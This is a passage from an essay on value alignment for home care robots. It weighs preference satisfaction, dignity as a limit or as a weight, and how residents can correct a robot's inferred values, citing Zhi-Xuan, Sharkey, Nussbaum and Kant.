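Misselhorn doesn't think such distorted answers justify letting experts decide instead. She argues that people in a liberal democracy have the right to choose their own idea of a good life, and that reasonable people choose very different ones. She would discuss doubtful answers with the people concerned and also use Nussbaum's list of capabilities, which are things people need to be able to do or be to live well. They include bodily health, bodily integrity and the chance to form one's own idea of the good.

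The list can't show which of a resident's preferences are adaptive, but the robot can use it to choose what to ask her about. If she has never objected when people walk in, the robot can say, "I could knock first. Would you like that?" Designers can also avoid much of the problem by having the robot knock unless she tells it not to bother, so that it never takes her silence as permission to walk in.

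### Are preferences the wrong target?

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) go further in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* and argue that AI systems should not aim to satisfy preferences at all. They reason that a preference ranks one option above another but leaves out the person's reason for the ranking, which a robot needs to predict what she would endorse in a new situation. People construct their preferences from values and reasons, so a robot should try to understand those values and reasons.

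They also argue that some values have no common scale. Suppose she can't choose between a camera at home and a room in a care home. If she valued the two equally, a slightly better camera would lead her to choose the camera, but often she remains just as torn. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a preferential gap, in which she neither prefers one option nor finds them equally good. A weighted sum can't represent such a gap because it always scores one option higher or both the same.

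A person's preferences can also change, and when the change doesn't come from better information, it isn't obvious which version of the person to obey. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore want AI systems to follow standards suited to their role, which the people affected should negotiate and agree on. A general-purpose helper should meet the standard of a good assistant, which doesn't assume it knows for certain what the person it helps prefers and doesn't manipulate her. It puts her considered values ahead of a passing request when the two conflict, and it leaves really hard choices to her.

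Such an assistant would still learn what each person prefers, but would treat this as information about how to help her well. It wouldn't conclude from years of bad treatment that she deserves more of it. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) builds on this argument and adds that a system trained on a fixed set of people's ratings keeps following those ratings even as the people change.

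A good assistant sometimes has to act before anybody can choose. Leaving the decision to the resident works well at breakfast, but it doesn't help when she has stopped answering. People may also disagree about what a good assistant would do, which raises the family dispute again in another form. But the focus groups largely agreed that Louis's robot should call for help if he fell and stayed down. That looks more like a standard for the role of assistant than a sum of their preferences.

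Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think numerical weights can work in narrow situations where people are willing to trade one thing for another, such as price against quality when buying groceries. Deciding how long a robot should wait before it knocks seems narrow enough. But whether it may overrule her refusal of help is a sharp moral dilemma, and they think weights are inappropriate for those.

### Can dignity be traded at all?

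In the weighted sum, a gain in safety can make up for a loss of dignity, as it often does in ordinary life. People let nurses wash them and agree to wear hospital gowns that don't close at the back, because they want to get well. Someone who claims never to trade dignity may be making the trade without admitting it.

Immanuel Kant took the opposite view. He wrote that something with a price can be replaced by an equivalent, while something with dignity is above all price and has no equivalent. If every person has dignity in this sense, no amount of safety could replace the resident's. She wouldn't lose any by lying half-dressed on the floor, though other people could still fail to respect it.

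In *Robots and Human Dignity*, the computer scientist Amanda Sharkey (2014) points out that people use the word "dignity" in contradictory ways. Some mean the inviolable worth of every human being, and others mean something a person can have more or less of. Sharkey uses the capability approach to judge care robots, asking what a robot lets an older person do. A robot that helps someone get to the toilet alone can enhance their dignity, and one that keeps them from people or places they need can reduce it. She concludes that the approach has advantages over other accounts of dignity but needs to be adapted to the last part of life.

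Nussbaum, whose version of the capability approach is the best known, holds that everyone is entitled to a minimum of each central capability, and that a surplus of one doesn't make up for too little of another. Her account therefore doesn't fit neatly into a weighted sum, though trading one capability for another is less of a problem above the minimum.

A robot can do this by treating dignity as a limit and discarding every action that crosses it before comparing the rest. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention this option and a stricter one, giving one value absolute priority over the others. Suppose the robot has good reason to think that the resident has fallen, and that she gives dignity a weight of 0.2 and safety 0.8. The scores are invented and use the earlier scale from −10 to +10.

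| Action | Dignity | Safety | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go in and film her for a nurse | −9 | +10 | 6.2 |
| Go in with the camera off | −3 | +8 | 5.8 |
| Keep waiting | +5 | −8 | −5.4 |

The weighted sum favours filming her, as it would for anyone who gives dignity a weight below 0.25. A limit of −5 on dignity rules out filming, so the robot goes in with its camera off. If dignity has absolute priority, the robot keeps waiting, because waiting has the highest dignity score (+5) and safety would count only to break a tie. Absolute priority is therefore a poor way to protect her, while the limit gives a sensible answer in this case.

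The +5 for waiting is questionable, since hours on a cold floor in wet clothes are undignified too. If waiting scored −7 and going in −6, every action would break the limit and the robot could choose none of them. It is therefore better to limit what the robot does than how much dignity she ends up with, because the robot can always obey a rule like "Never film her undressed."

She may also see her dignity differently from how the designer sees it. Some people would rather have a nurse watch them through a camera for two minutes than have a neighbour find them. If dignity includes a person's right to run her own life, a limit she can never lift also violates it. She should be able to lift the ban on filming by saying so clearly beforehand, but the robot should never infer her permission from her behaviour.

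The earlier rule that the robot must try to reach a person after 30 minutes' silence is a harder case. The focus groups would have kept such an alert on for Louis. But a woman who lives alone without a robot is free to lie on her floor without anyone being told, and buying a robot shouldn't take that freedom away. If she understands the risk and still refuses the alert after talking it over with somebody she trusts, her refusal should probably stand. The robot could ask her again every few months in case she has changed her mind.

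### Contesting the robot's picture

However a designer settles these disputes, the robot will sometimes be wrong about a person's values, and she can't correct its guesses if she doesn't know what they are. Showing her the numbers would help very little, because "privacy 0.71" means nothing to someone who doesn't know the scale. She could judge a statement of what the robot plans to do and why, such as "If you don't answer, I'll wait 25 minutes before I knock, because you shut the bathroom door even when you're alone." If she actually shuts the door to keep out a draught, she could then tell the robot.

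*P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, a project page from the National University of Singapore's medical school, describes a predictor along these lines that shows which values drive each recommendation and points out inconsistencies. The page reports 86.7% agreement between participants and an early prototype. People may agree partly because an explanation sounds reasonable, and language models are good at producing such explanations. It is safer to show her evidence she can check. Earp and colleagues imagine a predictor that cites an email in which a man said he would never want to be kept alive if he could not communicate. A robot could likewise tell her which evenings it based its guess on.

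Her correction then has to count for more than another piece of evidence. The robot in the camera example considers three possible privacy weights and has a β of 3. After ten evenings with the camera off, it is 99.6% sure of the highest weight. If she tells it that she cares more about safety, and it treats her words like one evening with the camera on, it will still be 98.4% sure. By Funer and Hempeler's distinction, the robot's mistake is to treat her decision as a clue. What she says about her own priorities should replace the estimate unless there is serious doubt about whether she understands.

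The resident also needs to know when somebody else has influenced the robot. When a family carer suggests a goal for an ElliQ user, the robot presents it to the user and promotes it only if she agrees, though health professionals can set some goals directly, such as medication instructions. After any unexpected entry, a care robot should also tell the resident what it did and what it had assumed, while she still remembers the day well enough to disagree.

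Some residents will find all this difficult, and a frail woman may not want to challenge the machine that helps her out of bed. She needs someone to complain to other than the manufacturer or the relative whose wishes the robot may be following. She should also be able to turn off the guessing and keep the robot. It could then follow a few simple rules she chose, such as knocking after 20 minutes and phoning her neighbour if she doesn't reply. If she can get rid of the profile only by sending the robot back, she may put up with being watched because she needs the help.
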